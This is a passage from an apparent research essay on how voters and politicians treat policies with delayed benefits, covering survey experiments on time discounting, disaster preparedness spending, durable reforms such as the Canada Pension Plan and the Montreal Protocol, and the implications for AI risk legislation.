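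| Feature of the policy | Change in the chance of being chosen (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Benefits in 5–10 years instead of 0–2 | no detectable change |
| Benefits in 20–30 years instead of 0–2 | −3.7 |
| Decision by the European Union instead of a Finnish authority | −5.7 |
| Experts or politicians sceptical instead of both in favour | about −6 |
| Large tax rise instead of none | about −19 |
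| Education policy instead of immigration policy | about +23 |

Delaying the benefits by a generation reduced support for a policy less than a split between experts and politicians did, and about a fifth as much as a large tax rise. Tax rises may also reduce support more when the benefits are delayed. A small tax rise made almost no difference to support for policies with early benefits but lowered it by about seven points when the benefits were 20 to 30 years away. That result only just reached statistical significance, and Christensen and Rapeli tested many such combinations, so it could be due to chance. If it holds, even a small tax rise would reduce support for a policy against a distant danger.

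Sparkman, Lee and Macdonald (2021) ran a conjoint experiment in Japan that varied when and where policies would save lives. According to Barnfield (2024), in *Policy discounting across and beyond the lifespan*, they found that support fell in a roughly straight line as the delay grew, up to 50 years. Both this result and the Finnish one, where support did not fall for the first ten years, are consistent with a slow, steady decline. If support in Finland fell in a straight line by 3.7 points over about 24 years, it would have fallen by only one point at five to ten years, which a survey of 830 people would probably miss.

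### Policies that pay off after the voter's death

People might prefer early benefits because they expect to be alive to see them. If so, voters would worry much less about a danger expected after their death than about one expected just before it. Comparing young and old people can't show whether this is true, because both might prefer benefits within their lifetimes. Barnfield therefore asked people of different ages to choose between policies whose benefits would arrive before and after their own deaths.

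For *Policy Discounting Across and Beyond the Lifespan*, Barnfield surveyed 2,405 people in the United Kingdom on 17 April 2023, about 800 each from the age groups 20–34, 35–54 and 55 and over. They made eight choices between policies that would save 500 to 100,000 British lives and cost £10 million to £500 million. The policies dealt with healthcare, security, environmental protection or natural disasters. Respondents were told that the government would pay the whole cost immediately and that the benefits would come later (the instructions are reprinted in the paper's supplement).

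About half of the respondents read that a policy would pay off within their lifetime, shortly after the end of their life, or long after it. They were 8 percentage points less likely to choose a policy that paid off shortly after their life ended than one that paid off within their lifetime, and 14 points less likely to choose one that paid off long after. The other half saw a delay of 10, 30, 50, 65 or 100 years. Among the oldest group, a delay of 50 years lowered the chance of choosing a policy by 19 points compared with a delay of 10 years, and a delay of 100 years lowered it by 32.

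If people cared mainly about living to see the benefits, support would drop sharply over the range of delays in which they expected to die and change little at shorter or longer delays. Barnfield assumed that people die between the ages of 75 and 85 and calculated the corresponding range for each age group. The table compares the drop over that range with the drop between delays of 65 and 100 years, when most respondents would already be dead. The figures per decade adjust for the different lengths of the two periods.

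| Age group | Delay that spans the likely end of life | Points lost | Points lost per decade | Points lost from 65 to 100 years | Points lost per decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–34 | 50 to 65 years | 4 | 2.7 | 12 | 3.4 |
| 35–54 | 30 to 50 years | 7 | 3.5 | 10 | 2.9 |
| 55 and over | 10 to 30 years | 10 | 5.0 | 8 | 2.3 |

In the two younger groups, support fell at about the same pace in both periods. In the oldest group it fell faster in the earlier period, but there was no sudden change at the end of life to match the predicted drop. Between 30 and 50 years, when most of that group would expect to be dead, support still fell almost as fast, by 4.5 points a decade. The pace then slowed gradually.

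The pattern held when Barnfield used respondents' own estimates of how long they would live, which 1,995 of them gave three months later. It also held when he split people by political ideology, by how much they think about the future, and by how far they believe that everyone's welfare matters equally. Non-parents chose policies that paid off within their lifetimes 57 per cent of the time and those that paid off long afterwards 41 per cent of the time, compared with 59 and 43 per cent for parents. Gazmararian found that becoming a parent raised support for climate action, so having children may make people care more about a particular problem without making them more patient in general.

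People cared more about how many lives a policy saved than when it saved them, and much preferred saving 100,000 lives in the distant future to saving 500 within their own lifetimes. This preference doesn't require much patience, since the later policy saves 200 times as many lives. Even if the wait were 100 years, anyone with a discount rate below about 5.4 per cent a year would choose it. The median respondent in Cropper and colleagues' survey, who valued 44 lives in a century as much as one life today, would have chosen it too. Barnfield's result shows that a large enough benefit can outweigh a long delay, but not how large the benefit has to be.

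Barnfield suggests that uncertainty probably explains the preference for early benefits, because doubt about long-term promises grows with time regardless of when a voter dies. The experiment ruled out one rival explanation but did not test this one. A general preference for sooner over later would produce the same gradual decline in support.

### Why studies disagree about trust

If people discount future benefits because they doubt the government will deliver them, those who trust their government should care less about timing. Christensen and Rapeli tested this in Finland and found no significant difference between people with low and high political trust. But researchers elsewhere have found that trust matters a great deal.

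Fairbrother, Arrhenius and colleagues (2021), in *Governing for Future Generations*, surveyed people in Sweden, Spain, South Korea and China about policies to reduce either global warming or the national debt. They chose these policies because in many countries the left is keener to reduce warming and the right to reduce debt. Support for both rose with concern for future generations, but more with political trust. Trusting people were more confident that the policies would work, more willing to make sacrifices for others and more optimistic about future living standards. People who expected their descendants to be richer were more willing to sacrifice, although economists often argue that the present should sacrifice less for richer descendants. In Germany, Busemeyer and Beiser-McGrath (2024), in *Social policy, public investment or the environment?*, likewise found that trusting people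 were more supportive of long-term investment, especially in education and renewable energy.

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies tested different things. The German and four-country studies tested whether trusting people support long-term policies more. Christensen and Rapeli tested whether trusting people are less sensitive to when a policy pays off. The formula from the worked example, q × s^t × B / (1 + r)^t, shows why the answers can differ. Doubting an agency's competence lowers q, the chance that the policy works, which reduces the policy's value by the same proportion whether the benefit is five or 40 years away. Expecting a later government to abandon the policy lowers s, the yearly chance that it survives, and that loss grows with time. If s is 0.99, the policy keeps 95 per cent of its value after five years and 67 per cent after 40. In the worked example, where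 s was 0.95, it kept 77 and 13 per cent. Trust in an agency's competence could therefore raise support at every date without changing the effect of delay.

The kind of trust matters too. Christensen and Rapeli's Finnish study combined trust in parliament, politicians and political parties into one score, which made no difference to the effect of timing. Jacobs and Matthews found the same with a similarly general scale in their American pension study, where only the question about wasted tax money made a difference.

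The Finnish experiment also gave trust less chance to affect people's answers. Christensen and Rapeli told respondents how likely each policy was to work, so distrustful people had less need to guess whether it would, and some of the policies required no tax rise. In the pension study, distrust mattered most when people had to think about paying and had read no reassurance. Only 87 Finns scored high on trust, and delay had a small effect to begin with, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference between the trust groups.

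The most defensible reading is that people support long-term policy more when they are confident it will be delivered. This confidence seems to reduce the penalty for delay mainly when a policy has a visible cost and voters have to judge for themselves whether the government will follow through. The Finnish experiment comes closest to testing this directly, because it varied the date, the deciding authority and the tax rise together. The penalty for delay did not differ significantly between authorities, but respondents were told the odds of success, so they had less to judge for themselves.

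### What the experiments leave out

All these experiments measured stated support for invented policies. The policies' costs were also small. Even Barnfield's most expensive policy, at £500 million, would cost about £7 per UK resident. The Finnish tax question came closer to a real sacrifice, and a large tax rise reduced support much more than any delay did.

Barnfield also told people how many lives a policy would save without mentioning that it might fail. Law and colleagues found that uncertainty lowers the value people put on future lives, particularly more distant ones. Delay would probably reduce support for a real policy, whose success nobody can guarantee, more than it did for Barnfield's policies.

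Nobody campaigned against these proposals either. Real opponents would draw attention to the costs and question whether the government could deliver, which should make delay more damaging if Jacobs and Matthews are right. Party loyalty can also outweigh timing. In November 2013, Bolsen, Reifler and Shapiro, in *Discounting or Ideology?*, told 801 Americans that action on climate change had to come immediately, within one year or within ten years, or gave them no deadline. On average, the deadline had no effect on support for a cap on emissions or a larger climate budget. Ideology had a large effect, and conservatives were more supportive when the deadline was further away. The participants were paid online workers, more educated than most Americans, and may have already made up their minds about climate change. Still, the result suggests that if AI became as partisan as climate change, warnings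 of imminent danger might put some voters off.

The last omission, and the most serious for AI, is that no policy offered a small reduction in the chance of an enormous loss. They all offered an expected benefit, such as a solvent pension scheme or a stated number of lives saved. Suppose an AI disaster would kill ten million people and a law would cut its probability by one percentage point. On average, the law would save 100,000 lives, the largest number in Barnfield's experiment. But in 99 cases out of 100 it would make no difference, and nobody could tell afterwards whether it had. When Law and colleagues' participants had to weigh probabilities, they barely distinguished between saving one person and saving ten. Barnfield's finding that the number of lives saved matters more than when they are saved may therefore not apply to policies that only reduce a risk.

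### What to expect for AI risk policy

These results predict that the expected date of an AI catastrophe will modestly affect support for preventing it. In the American pension study, support fell by about 5 points on a 100-point scale when benefits moved from five to ten years away. In Finland, support did not detectably fall between the shortest delay and a delay of five to ten years. If voters expect the danger within a decade, delay alone should reduce support for an AI law by a few points at most. For a danger 20 to 40 years away, the Finnish and American results suggest a loss of 4 to 10 points. The British results show larger losses, and the loss would grow if the law had a visible cost or if its supporters could describe the benefits only vaguely.

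Support should also not fall sharply among people who expect to die before the danger arrives. A 70-year-old who thinks advanced AI is 30 years away should be only slightly less supportive than one who thinks it is 15 years away. Campaigners would therefore gain little by persuading older voters that they will live to see a catastrophe. They would gain more by persuading them that the catastrophe would be very large, provided that voters treat a reduced chance of disaster as a real benefit.

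The choice of agency should matter at least as much as the date. In the petrol-tax experiment, support was a third higher under a trusted institution than under Congress, and the increase was greatest among conservatives. An AI law might win more support if it named a body that voters already trust with technical work, like the Army Corps of Engineers for infrastructure. If the law charged AI companies a fee for safety tests, reserving the money for testing might also help. Making the regulator independent of politicians might not reassure people, since unelected officials did little to raise support in the American experiments. But those officials managed budgets, and voters may worry less about a safety regulator wasting money than about it failing to understand the models or giving in to the companies. None of these experiments measured that kind of distrust.

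Public support should also depend on who pays. Busemeyer and Beiser-McGrath found that Germans' preferred way to fund long-term investment was to raise income taxes on the rich. A law whose costs seem to fall on a few AI companies has a similar advantage, but it would lose that advantage if opponents convinced voters that it would raise the prices they pay or slow medical progress.

Researchers could test these predictions together by describing the same AI law to everyone while varying the date of the danger, the agency in charge and the cost to the respondent. If doubt about delivery is the main obstacle to support, changing the agency should affect support more than moving the danger from 20 years away to five, and the date should matter most to people who do not trust the agency. If impatience is the main obstacle, the date should matter about equally to everyone. One experiment has already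 tested the part about dates by varying when advanced AI is expected to arrive.

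## How voters and politicians treat prevention in practice

Stated support for prevention helps a politician only if people vote on it, and natural disasters are a good test of whether they do. Governments can spend on flood defences beforehand or compensation afterwards, and disasters happen often enough for researchers to compare how voters respond to each.

### Voters reward relief but not preparedness

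Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, matched federal disaster spending to the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in nearly all 3,141 U.S. counties. They counted money spent after a disaster, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, as relief, and money spent in advance, such as on flood control and emergency planning, as preparedness. They compared each county with itself over time and removed nationwide swings, so neither a county's usual party loyalty nor a bad year for the president's party could explain the result.

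Healy and Malhotra found that voters rewarded disaster relief spending. When relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person in the three years before an election, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points there. They estimate that each extra vote cost about $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out a reward as large as the one for relief. Preparedness spending during the previous presidential term didn't help the president's party either, even in counties later hit by a disaster.

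The table shows federal spending per person in the three years before each election, in 2008 dollars. It leaves out fire department grants that grew after the September 2001 attacks and mostly concerned terrorism.

| Election | Relief | Preparedness |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | $5.00 | $1.41 |
| 1992 | $7.20 | $1.00 |
| 1996 | $37.42 | $1.11 |
| 2000 | $34.50 | $1.59 |
| 2004 | $68.18 | $0.53 |

Voters' behaviour gave presidents a reason to spend this way, but it may not be the only cause. Officials at the federal disaster agency, FEMA, told Healy and Malhotra that the shift in spending came partly from criticism of how the government had treated victims of the Loma Prieta earthquake and Hurricane Andrew.

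### How much a dollar of preparedness saves

The neglect of preparedness matters only if preparedness works, so Healy and Malhotra compared the damage in each county with what the government had spent there on preparedness over the previous two election cycles, each covering the three years before a presidential election. Spending 1 per cent more was associated with 0.105 per cent less damage. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so that reduction is worth $49.4 million, while 1 per cent of preparedness spending was $6.7 million. That works out to $7.37 of damage avoided within a single cycle for each dollar spent.

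A levee keeps protecting people after the first election cycle. Healy and Malhotra assumed that preparedness loses 6 per cent of its effect each year and that money could earn 4 per cent elsewhere. With elections four years apart, the savings in each cycle are worth about two-thirds of those in the cycle before. The savings from all cycles, including the first, add up to about $15 after discounting.

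Several things could distort this figure. Preparedness money tends to go to places that have just suffered a disaster, and damage usually falls after an exceptionally bad period whatever the government does. A naive comparison would credit the spending with that fall. Healy and Malhotra therefore controlled for earlier damage, which cut the estimated effect by about a fifth. They could not control for every difference between counties. Those that seek federal grants may also enforce stricter building codes, for example. The estimate is also an average over past projects. If governments do the most urgent work first, further spending will save less per dollar than this average.

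The 0.105 per cent estimate is also uncertain, with a margin of error from roughly 0.02 to 0.19 per cent, so the saving within one cycle could be anywhere between about $1.60 and $13. Even the lowest figure exceeds the cost, so the conclusion that the government spent too little on preparedness is better supported than the well-known figure usually cited with it.

### Why the election results do not show impatience

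Healy and Malhotra's own tests gave little support to impatience as the explanation, although they called voters myopic. Relief in the year before an election won about as many votes as relief spread over three years. Voters did not reward preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term, so the problem was not simply that the benefits arrived under a later president. Voters also rewarded large projects no more than small ones.

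Healy and Malhotra found that direct payments to individuals won votes, while relief that a whole community shared, such as clearing debris, did not. Only 0.4 per cent of preparedness spending went to individuals, so the data cannot show whether voters dislike prevention or are indifferent to any benefit that isn't paid to them directly. The study also had no measure of news coverage, and many voters may never have heard of the preparedness projects in their county.

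The evidence that voters reward relief spending also has a weakness. Counties that had voted more heavily for the president's party received more relief, about 1.8 per cent more for each extra percentage point of the vote. The analysis adjusts for the previous vote, but if presidents also sent more money to counties that were already shifting towards them, some of the apparent reward would have occurred without the payments.

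### How rational voters could punish prevention

*Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) offers an explanation for underspending on prevention that doesn't assume voters are impatient or ignorant of its benefits. In its formal model, voters are certain that incumbents spend less on prevention than would be good for voters. They still re-elect those incumbents, and would punish one who spent more, because they don't know politicians' motives.

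Suppose some officials are honest and others profit from prevention contracts, perhaps because a friend builds levees. Either kind can announce a levee, and no one will know for years whether it was worth the price. Dishonest officials propose big programmes more often because they want the contracts whether or not the programmes are needed. By election day the money has been spent and the vote can only decide who governs next, so a sensible voter will treat the levee as evidence about the official's honesty.

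A hypothetical example shows how strong that clue can be. Suppose 80 of every 100 officials are honest, and one in ten honest officials would propose a big programme, compared with six in ten dishonest ones. Eight honest and 12 dishonest officials would then propose one, so an official who does has only a 40 per cent chance of being honest, compared with 80 per cent for an unknown challenger. The voter therefore replaces the incumbent, even though they believe the levee is useful.

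Honest officials foresee this and drop the programme, and dishonest ones also hold back because they want to stay in office. Once everyone underspends, voters can't infer anything bad about an official from a small budget, and they have no reason to prefer a challenger who would do the same.

Experiments offer some support for the idea that suspicion of corruption turns voters against prevention. UConn Today, the University of Connecticut's news site, describes research by the political scientist Talbot Andrews and collaborators on how voters lose trust when they know that leaders can benefit personally from the policies those leaders support. Survey evidence is less supportive. In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) gave Americans a list of reasons to put relief ahead of prevention, and the risk of corruption was not among the most persuasive.

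### What voters want when they know about prevention

Gilens and colleagues surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 to measure directly the preferences that Healy and Malhotra had inferred from election returns. Sixty-nine per cent would prioritise preventing disasters over relief, and 20 per cent chose relief. Majorities of Republicans and of people with little trust in government also preferred prevention. Support fell only modestly after people read arguments for the other side. When asked what came to mind about disaster spending, before the survey had introduced either idea, about as many respondents mentioned prevention as relief.

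They also tested whether officials would benefit. Respondents rated a governor seeking re-election who had either raised taxes and cut other spending to fund more prevention or relief, or declined to do so. Increasing prevention spending helped the governor 3.3 times as much as increasing relief spending. The share who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 points for prevention and 1.5 points for relief.

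This contradicts the claim that voters care only about the cure, but it doesn't show that prevention wins elections. Respondents knew only the governor's spending decision and whether they had voted for the governor last time. A real voter has to hear about a levee and then weigh it against the economy, party loyalty and everything else in a campaign. The experiment removed the problems of publicity and salience that may explain the county results.

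Votes on the spending itself give a partial check on whether voters will pay for prevention. Gilens and colleagues found 11 state referendums since 1990 that dealt only with disaster preparedness and that legislatures had put to voters at a general election. Voters approved nine of them (82 per cent), compared with 75 per cent of all legislature-referred measures at general elections. A single different result would have erased the gap, and some of the votes came soon after a disaster, but voters still agreed to pay in most cases. Gailmard and Patty's argument is compatible with this, because voters in a referendum decide whether to build the levee, not whether to trust the person who proposed it.

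Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, asked 2,618 Americans how they would divide $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief. The median answer gave preparedness 48 per cent. Between 1985 and 2010, the federal government spent about 30 times as much on relief as on preparedness, so preparedness received roughly 3 per cent of the combined total. Living through a disaster made no consistent difference to people's answers. More patient people favoured preparedness slightly more.

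Bechtel and Mannino then told some respondents that better preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in 2005, from $100 billion to $7 billion. This raised the average allocation to preparedness by only $5.25 million, from $44.4 million to $49.7 million. In a second experiment, people considered a dam that would reduce flood damage by $20 million. Support was about 63 on a 100-point scale when the dam cost $14 million and nearly 5 points higher when it cost $2 million. Respondents therefore supported prevention more when they learned it was good value, but voters who weighed costs against benefits should have responded far more strongly to a 93 per cent saving.

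Few studies examine how voters judge a real official after prevention has succeeded or failed. Gilens and colleagues cite Arceneaux and Stein's 2006 research in a large American city that flooded shortly before a mayoral election. Most residents had a view on whether government policies had left their neighbourhood more or less prepared, and those views were related to opposition to the mayor. Voters there connected preparation with a politician, but only after the flood.

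### Local losers can outvote a satisfied majority

Relief benefits specific people who know they received it, and some long-term policies place their burdens on specific people in the same way. *Governments who push popular climate policies can be punished* (Stokes 2015) examines Ontario, Canada, where the provincial government promoted wind power. Most people favour such policies, but the governing party lost between 4 and 10 per cent of its vote share in areas where turbines went up. In *Electoral Backlash against Climate Policy*, the journal article behind that summary, Stokes describes weak supporters spread widely and strong opponents living near the projects.

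Residents can oppose a nearby wind turbine without being short-sighted, because they bear the noise and the changed view while everyone gets the climate benefit wherever they live. Wind power can therefore lose a government votes even when most voters support it, if opponents are more likely than supporters to change their vote over it.

Voters do not always punish the governing party for local turbines. In Minnesota between 2008 and 2018, gaining at least one turbine raised the governing party's vote in a precinct by an average of 1.8 to 9 percentage points, according to UConn Today. *Not in My Backyard?*, published in the Journal of Politics, reports that turbines helped Democratic candidates for the US Congress. One plausible reason for the difference is that a host community may see rent, jobs or tax revenue as well as a changed landscape. Stokes recommended involving residents more while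 developers plan a project. Local gains and losses seem to affect votes more than the distant benefit does.

### What politicians believe about voters

Politicians choose policies based on how they expect voters to react. Sheffer, Loewen and Lucas (2023), in *Long-term policymaking and politicians' beliefs about voters*, tested this by surveying more than 1,500 elected local politicians in Canada in 2020, 2021 and 2022.

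Each politician had to choose between two plans for a crumbling bridge. A quick repair would last ten years. A new bridge would last at least 60 years but would disrupt traffic for the five years it took to build. A majority chose the new bridge in every year. In 2021 and 2022, the researchers described the disruption more vividly, with long detours and frustrated residents, and shortened the quick repair from four months to ten weeks. Support for the new bridge fell by about 12 percentage points, and the drop was almost the same among politicians who answered both versions. Because the researchers made both changes at once, the worse traffic may not account for the whole drop.

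In 2022 the politicians also rated voters on a scale from short-term to long-term focus. Forty-eight per cent placed voters on the short-term side and 35 per cent on the long-term side. Those who thought voters focus on the short term were 16 percentage points less likely to choose the new bridge than those who thought the opposite. That gap was larger than the effect of the worse traffic.

Sheffer and colleagues found that Canadian local politicians were not reliably more short-sighted when an election was closer, which counts against the simplest version of the electoral explanation for short-termism. But these politicians usually win re-election, so they may have had little to fear. The study also measured the time to the next election in years, so it could have missed an effect that appears only in the last few months.

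The link between politicians' choices and their beliefs about voters is a correlation. A politician who likes new bridges may assume that voters do too. Sheffer and colleagues found that the link held after they accounted for each politician's earlier choices about the bridge, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. They didn't check whether the politicians were right about their voters.

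Officials can misjudge what voters want. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), in *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, surveyed American state legislators and the public. The public was equally interested in preparedness and relief, but according to Gilens and colleagues' account of the study, the legislators believed that their constituents cared more about relief.

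If politicians underestimate how much voters care about the future, they can produce short-term policy even in a country of patient voters, and the mistake can last. A politician who expects to lose votes by investing in prevention will not invest, or will do it quietly. Voters then hear nothing about prevention and have nobody to reward for it. The election results seem to confirm the politician's belief, and a rival who shares it will not campaign on the issue either. We would expect Healy and Malhotra's results if voters were indifferent to prevention, but also if they were interested and nobody had told them about it.

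Correcting the belief would not be enough by itself. Many people support prevention, but few press for it, and officials may pay more attention to a small group of people who have just lost their homes. *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party*, Georgia Tech's March 2026 summary of a study by Gilens and colleagues, noted recent cuts to federal funding for both relief and prevention.

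### AI measures whose success nobody can see

A flood tests a levee, and people can compare the town it protects with a town that has none. Healy and Malhotra could estimate the value of preparedness because they had thousands of counties to compare. There would be no second world to compare in the case of a worldwide AI catastrophe, so voters would have great difficulty telling a law that prevented one from a law that was never needed.

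Suppose that the chance of catastrophe is 2 per cent a year without a law and 1 per cent with a law that works. A voter initially thinks the law is equally likely to work or do nothing. The chance of four years without a catastrophe is 96 per cent if the law works and 92 per cent if it doesn't, so after a quiet presidential term the voter's confidence that it works rises from 50 to 51 per cent. A catastrophe during the term would cut it to 34 per cent. Even a perfectly rational voter therefore has almost no reason to reward politicians for a quiet term, though a catastrophe would be a good reason to be angry with them.

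Politicians who pass such a law should therefore expect its results to win them few votes, even if the public approves of it in polls. Its costs will be easier to see than its results and will fall mainly on a few companies. Stokes's findings suggest that a small group of losers can matter more in elections than a large majority that is only mildly grateful. These findings apply most directly where AI imposes costs on a particular place, as in the local disputes over data centres that reached voters in 2026.

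Politicians stand to gain more from acting after an incident than before one, because relief is popular and a vivid disaster can make prevention popular for a while. In 2006, the year after Katrina, California voters approved $4.1 billion of bonds for flood control. The measure won 64 per cent of the vote, with majorities even in areas that would gain little from the work. Public concern fades, however. In late 2006, 30 per cent of New Orleans residents named repairing the levees and pumps as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 per cent of voters there named flood protection as their top concern. The two questions differed, so the true decline was probably smaller. Even so, supporters of an AI law would be wise to have a bill ready before an incident. Relying on an incident to win support would fail if the first serious one were so catastrophic that no one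 could legislate afterwards.

Under Gailmard and Patty's argument, laws that somebody profits from carry an additional risk. If leading AI companies ask for mandatory testing that would burden their smaller rivals more, voters may take a politician's support for the law as a sign of closeness to the leading companies. They could vote against that politician even if they think testing is a good idea. Rules that kept officials from profiting and companies from choosing their own examiners might reduce this suspicion.

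Governments can also make prevention visible. Gilens and colleagues point out that people support spending on national defence in peacetime, although it brings them no obvious daily benefit. After September 2001, the US government invested heavily in airport security, which every passenger can see. In the late 1990s, FEMA's Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and involved local businesses and leaders in the work. From 1996 to 2000, the change in vote for the Democrats, who held the presidency, was 1.9 per cent better in these communities than elsewhere, though other differences between the places could explain that. Despite this possible electoral reward, the next administration cancelled the programme in February 2001. An earthquake struck the Seattle area the same day, and observers credited the programme with limiting the damage there.

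The nearest equivalent for AI would be a regulator that published what its tests had caught, such as a dangerous model that a company had to fix before release, or security holes that engineers had time to close because of a delay. These reports would give voters something to credit long before anyone could know whether a catastrophe had been avoided. They would also give officials a reason to favour tests that produce impressive counts over tests that look for rarer and worse failures. Healy and Malhotra suspected a similar problem with airline security, which they thought might receive too much attention because it is so visible.

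## Costly long-term policies that lasted and those that were reversed

Project Impact lasted about three years before a new administration cancelled it, while other costly long-term policies have survived for decades. The political scientist Eric Patashnik studied why some reforms last in *Reforms at Risk* (2008), a book about reforms that serve the general public, have no powerful interest group behind them and often run against politicians' incentives. According to Kelman's *How to sustain reforms* (2008), the book's main conclusion is that such reforms last best when they change institutions or the way officials make policy. Patashnik told the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, in 2021 that the political battle doesn't end when a law passes.

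Two American reforms illustrate the argument. Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978 and later closed the agency that had set their fares and routes. New airlines entered the market, old ones rebuilt their networks, and soon hardly anyone had both the means and the motive to restore the old system. The tax reform of 1986 swapped many tax breaks for lower rates, but it left the same congressional committees in charge and the same lobbyists with access to them. Congress restored many of the breaks over the following years.

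Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, created its own defenders, as pensions do. Patashnik and Zelizer write that President Lyndon Johnson was confident it would. A reform can also weaken without being repealed. Research reviewed in *Executive action that lasts* shows that political fights over implementation can steer a law away from its stated purpose.

Famous cases are a poor guide to how often governments reverse policies, because people remember the dramatic reversals. *How long do policy changes matter*, which draws on close votes in US state referendums, estimates that a policy's half-life is about 50 years. That implies a 1.4 per cent chance of repeal each year, far below the 5 per cent used in the worked example. At 1.4 per cent, a policy has a 57 per cent chance of lasting 40 years, compared with 13 per cent in the example. But the risk is higher in the early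 decades, and many of the referendum policies imposed no large cost on voters. All the cases below imposed such a cost, or would have if governments had funded them.

### Pension reforms in Canada and the United States

In the mid-1990s the Canada Pension Plan, a compulsory public pension, collected 5.6 per cent of covered earnings from workers and employers together. The population was ageing, and the government expected the rate to reach 14.2 per cent by 2030. In February 1997 the federal government and eight of the ten provinces agreed to raise it to 9.9 per cent by 2003 and hold it there, according to Department of Finance Canada's *Draft Legislation to Amend the Canada Pension Plan Tabled* (1997). The extra money would build a reserve fund worth five years of benefits instead of two, and managers independent of the government would invest it.

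This was a policy investment in Jacobs's strict sense, with a long wait for the return. The old schedule would not have reached 10.1 per cent until 2016, so contributors paid more than they otherwise would have until about 2015 and less after that.

Contributors could see the cost on every payslip, and opponents drew attention to it. One critic, in a speech recorded on openparliament.ca, called the plan a 73 per cent increase in payroll taxes and the largest in the country's history. (A rise from 5.8 per cent, the starting rate used in the speech, to 9.9 per cent is 71 per cent.) The reform also cut the long-term growth of benefits by about 10 per cent, according to testimony on openparliament.ca. But the government exempted everyone who was already retired or over 65 at the end of 1997, the people most likely to vote on the issue.

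British Columbia and Saskatchewan refused to sign the 1997 agreement to reform the Canada Pension Plan. In *MacKinnon Disappointed with CPP Agreement* (Government of Saskatchewan, 1997), Saskatchewan's finance minister complained that Ottawa was going ahead without the province. The deal still went through because changes to the plan need the consent of only two-thirds of the provinces with two-thirds of the population. The same rule has protected the reform since, because a later government would need that consent to undo it.

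The reform also guarded against political inaction. Ministers must review the plan's finances every three years. If the rate proves too low and they cannot agree on a remedy, contributions rise automatically and pensions stop keeping pace with inflation, so neither contributors nor pensioners gain from a stalemate. In 2026 the 9.9 per cent rate still finances the original plan, and workers pay an extra contribution for the larger pensions introduced from 2019. The fund held more than C$700 billion in 2025.

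The United States acted under more pressure, because by early 1983 the main Social Security trust fund was months from being unable to pay full pensions on time. A bipartisan commission reported on 20 January, and President Ronald Reagan signed a law based on its proposals on 20 April. According to Svahn and Ross's *Social Security Amendments of 1983*, the law brought forward payroll tax increases, delayed the yearly inflation adjustment by six months and taxed up to half of the benefits of better-off pensioners. It also required members of Congress and newly hired federal employees to join the scheme, so legislators had to pay the higher payroll tax too.

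The most far-sighted measure raised the retirement age. The age for a full pension would rise from 65 to 67 over 22 years, with an 11-year pause at 66, according to the Social Security Administration's *Retirement Age*. The oldest people affected were about 45 when the law passed. The first to face the full increase, those born in 1960, turn 67 in 2027. Congress had effectively voted for a benefit cut that most of its members would never have to defend in office, and no later Congress has reversed it.

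Congress did reverse another part of the law. In 1983 it reduced benefits for people who also drew a pension from a job outside Social Security, as many teachers and police officers did. The Congressional Research Service's *Social Security* records that the 118th Congress repealed this rule, along with a similar one for spouses. The repeal became law in January 2025, at a cost of about $196 billion over ten years. The higher retirement age takes far more money from far more people, but it rose by a few months at a time and applied to everyone. Public employees saw the pension rule as a penalty aimed at them, and their unions campaigned against it for decades. The rule lasted 41 years before it was repealed, so the policies that have survived so far may not be permanent either.

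The 1983 law did not solve the problem permanently. The trustees expect the main fund to run out in the early 2030s, so Congress faces much the same choice again.

### The ozone treaty

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were cheap and safe to use in refrigerators, aerosols and foam, but they destroyed the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve production by the end of the 1990s. Scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica two years earlier, which gave governments strong evidence of danger, but the full benefit of acting was decades away. Scientists expect ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

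The cost of the Montreal Protocol fell on a small number of chemical companies and their industrial customers, and consumers barely noticed. The chemical industry had fought regulation for years, but in 1988 DuPont, the largest producer, announced that it would stop making CFCs. It expected to sell the substitutes, and once it had invested in them, a return to cheap CFCs would have hurt it. The treaty thus gave a leading opponent a stake in enforcement, the kind of change Patashnik's argument emphasises.

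Negotiators also put pressure on countries to join by requiring members to restrict trade in the chemicals with non-members. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply, and from the early 1990s a fund financed by richer ones paid their conversion costs. Governments could tighten limits on chemicals already covered without ratifying a new treaty, and by 1992 they had replaced the 50 per cent cut with a phase-out in rich countries, due by 1996. As of 2026, every UN member state belongs, and a 2016 amendment extends the treaty to some substitutes that warm the climate.

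The ozone treaty is the most encouraging case, but it was also the easiest, because substitutes arrived quickly and cost less than industry had predicted. A treaty banning something that had no replacement would have faced much stronger opposition.

### Carbon prices in Australia and Canada

In July 2012, Australia introduced a carbon price, which charged about 350 large emitters A$23 for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emitted. Households paid indirectly through higher electricity bills. The Treasury expected the average household to pay A$9.90 more a week and get A$10.10 back, mainly through income tax cuts and higher pensions and family payments.

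The compensation did not save the carbon price. Prime Minister Julia Gillard had promised before the 2010 election that her government would not introduce a carbon tax, so opponents could present the price as a broken promise as well as a cost. Tony Abbott made repeal the centre of the opposition's campaign, won the 2013 election and abolished the price in July 2014. His government let households keep the tax cuts that had already taken effect, so the compensation meant to build support for the policy gave voters who had come out ahead no reason to defend it.

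Canada avoided that mistake. From April 2019 the federal government put a carbon charge on household fuel in provinces without an adequate carbon price, starting at C$20 a tonne, and returned most of the money as rebates that would end if the charge did. According to a parliamentary estimate that counted only direct costs, about 80 per cent of households received more than they paid, because the rebates did not depend on how much fuel they used.

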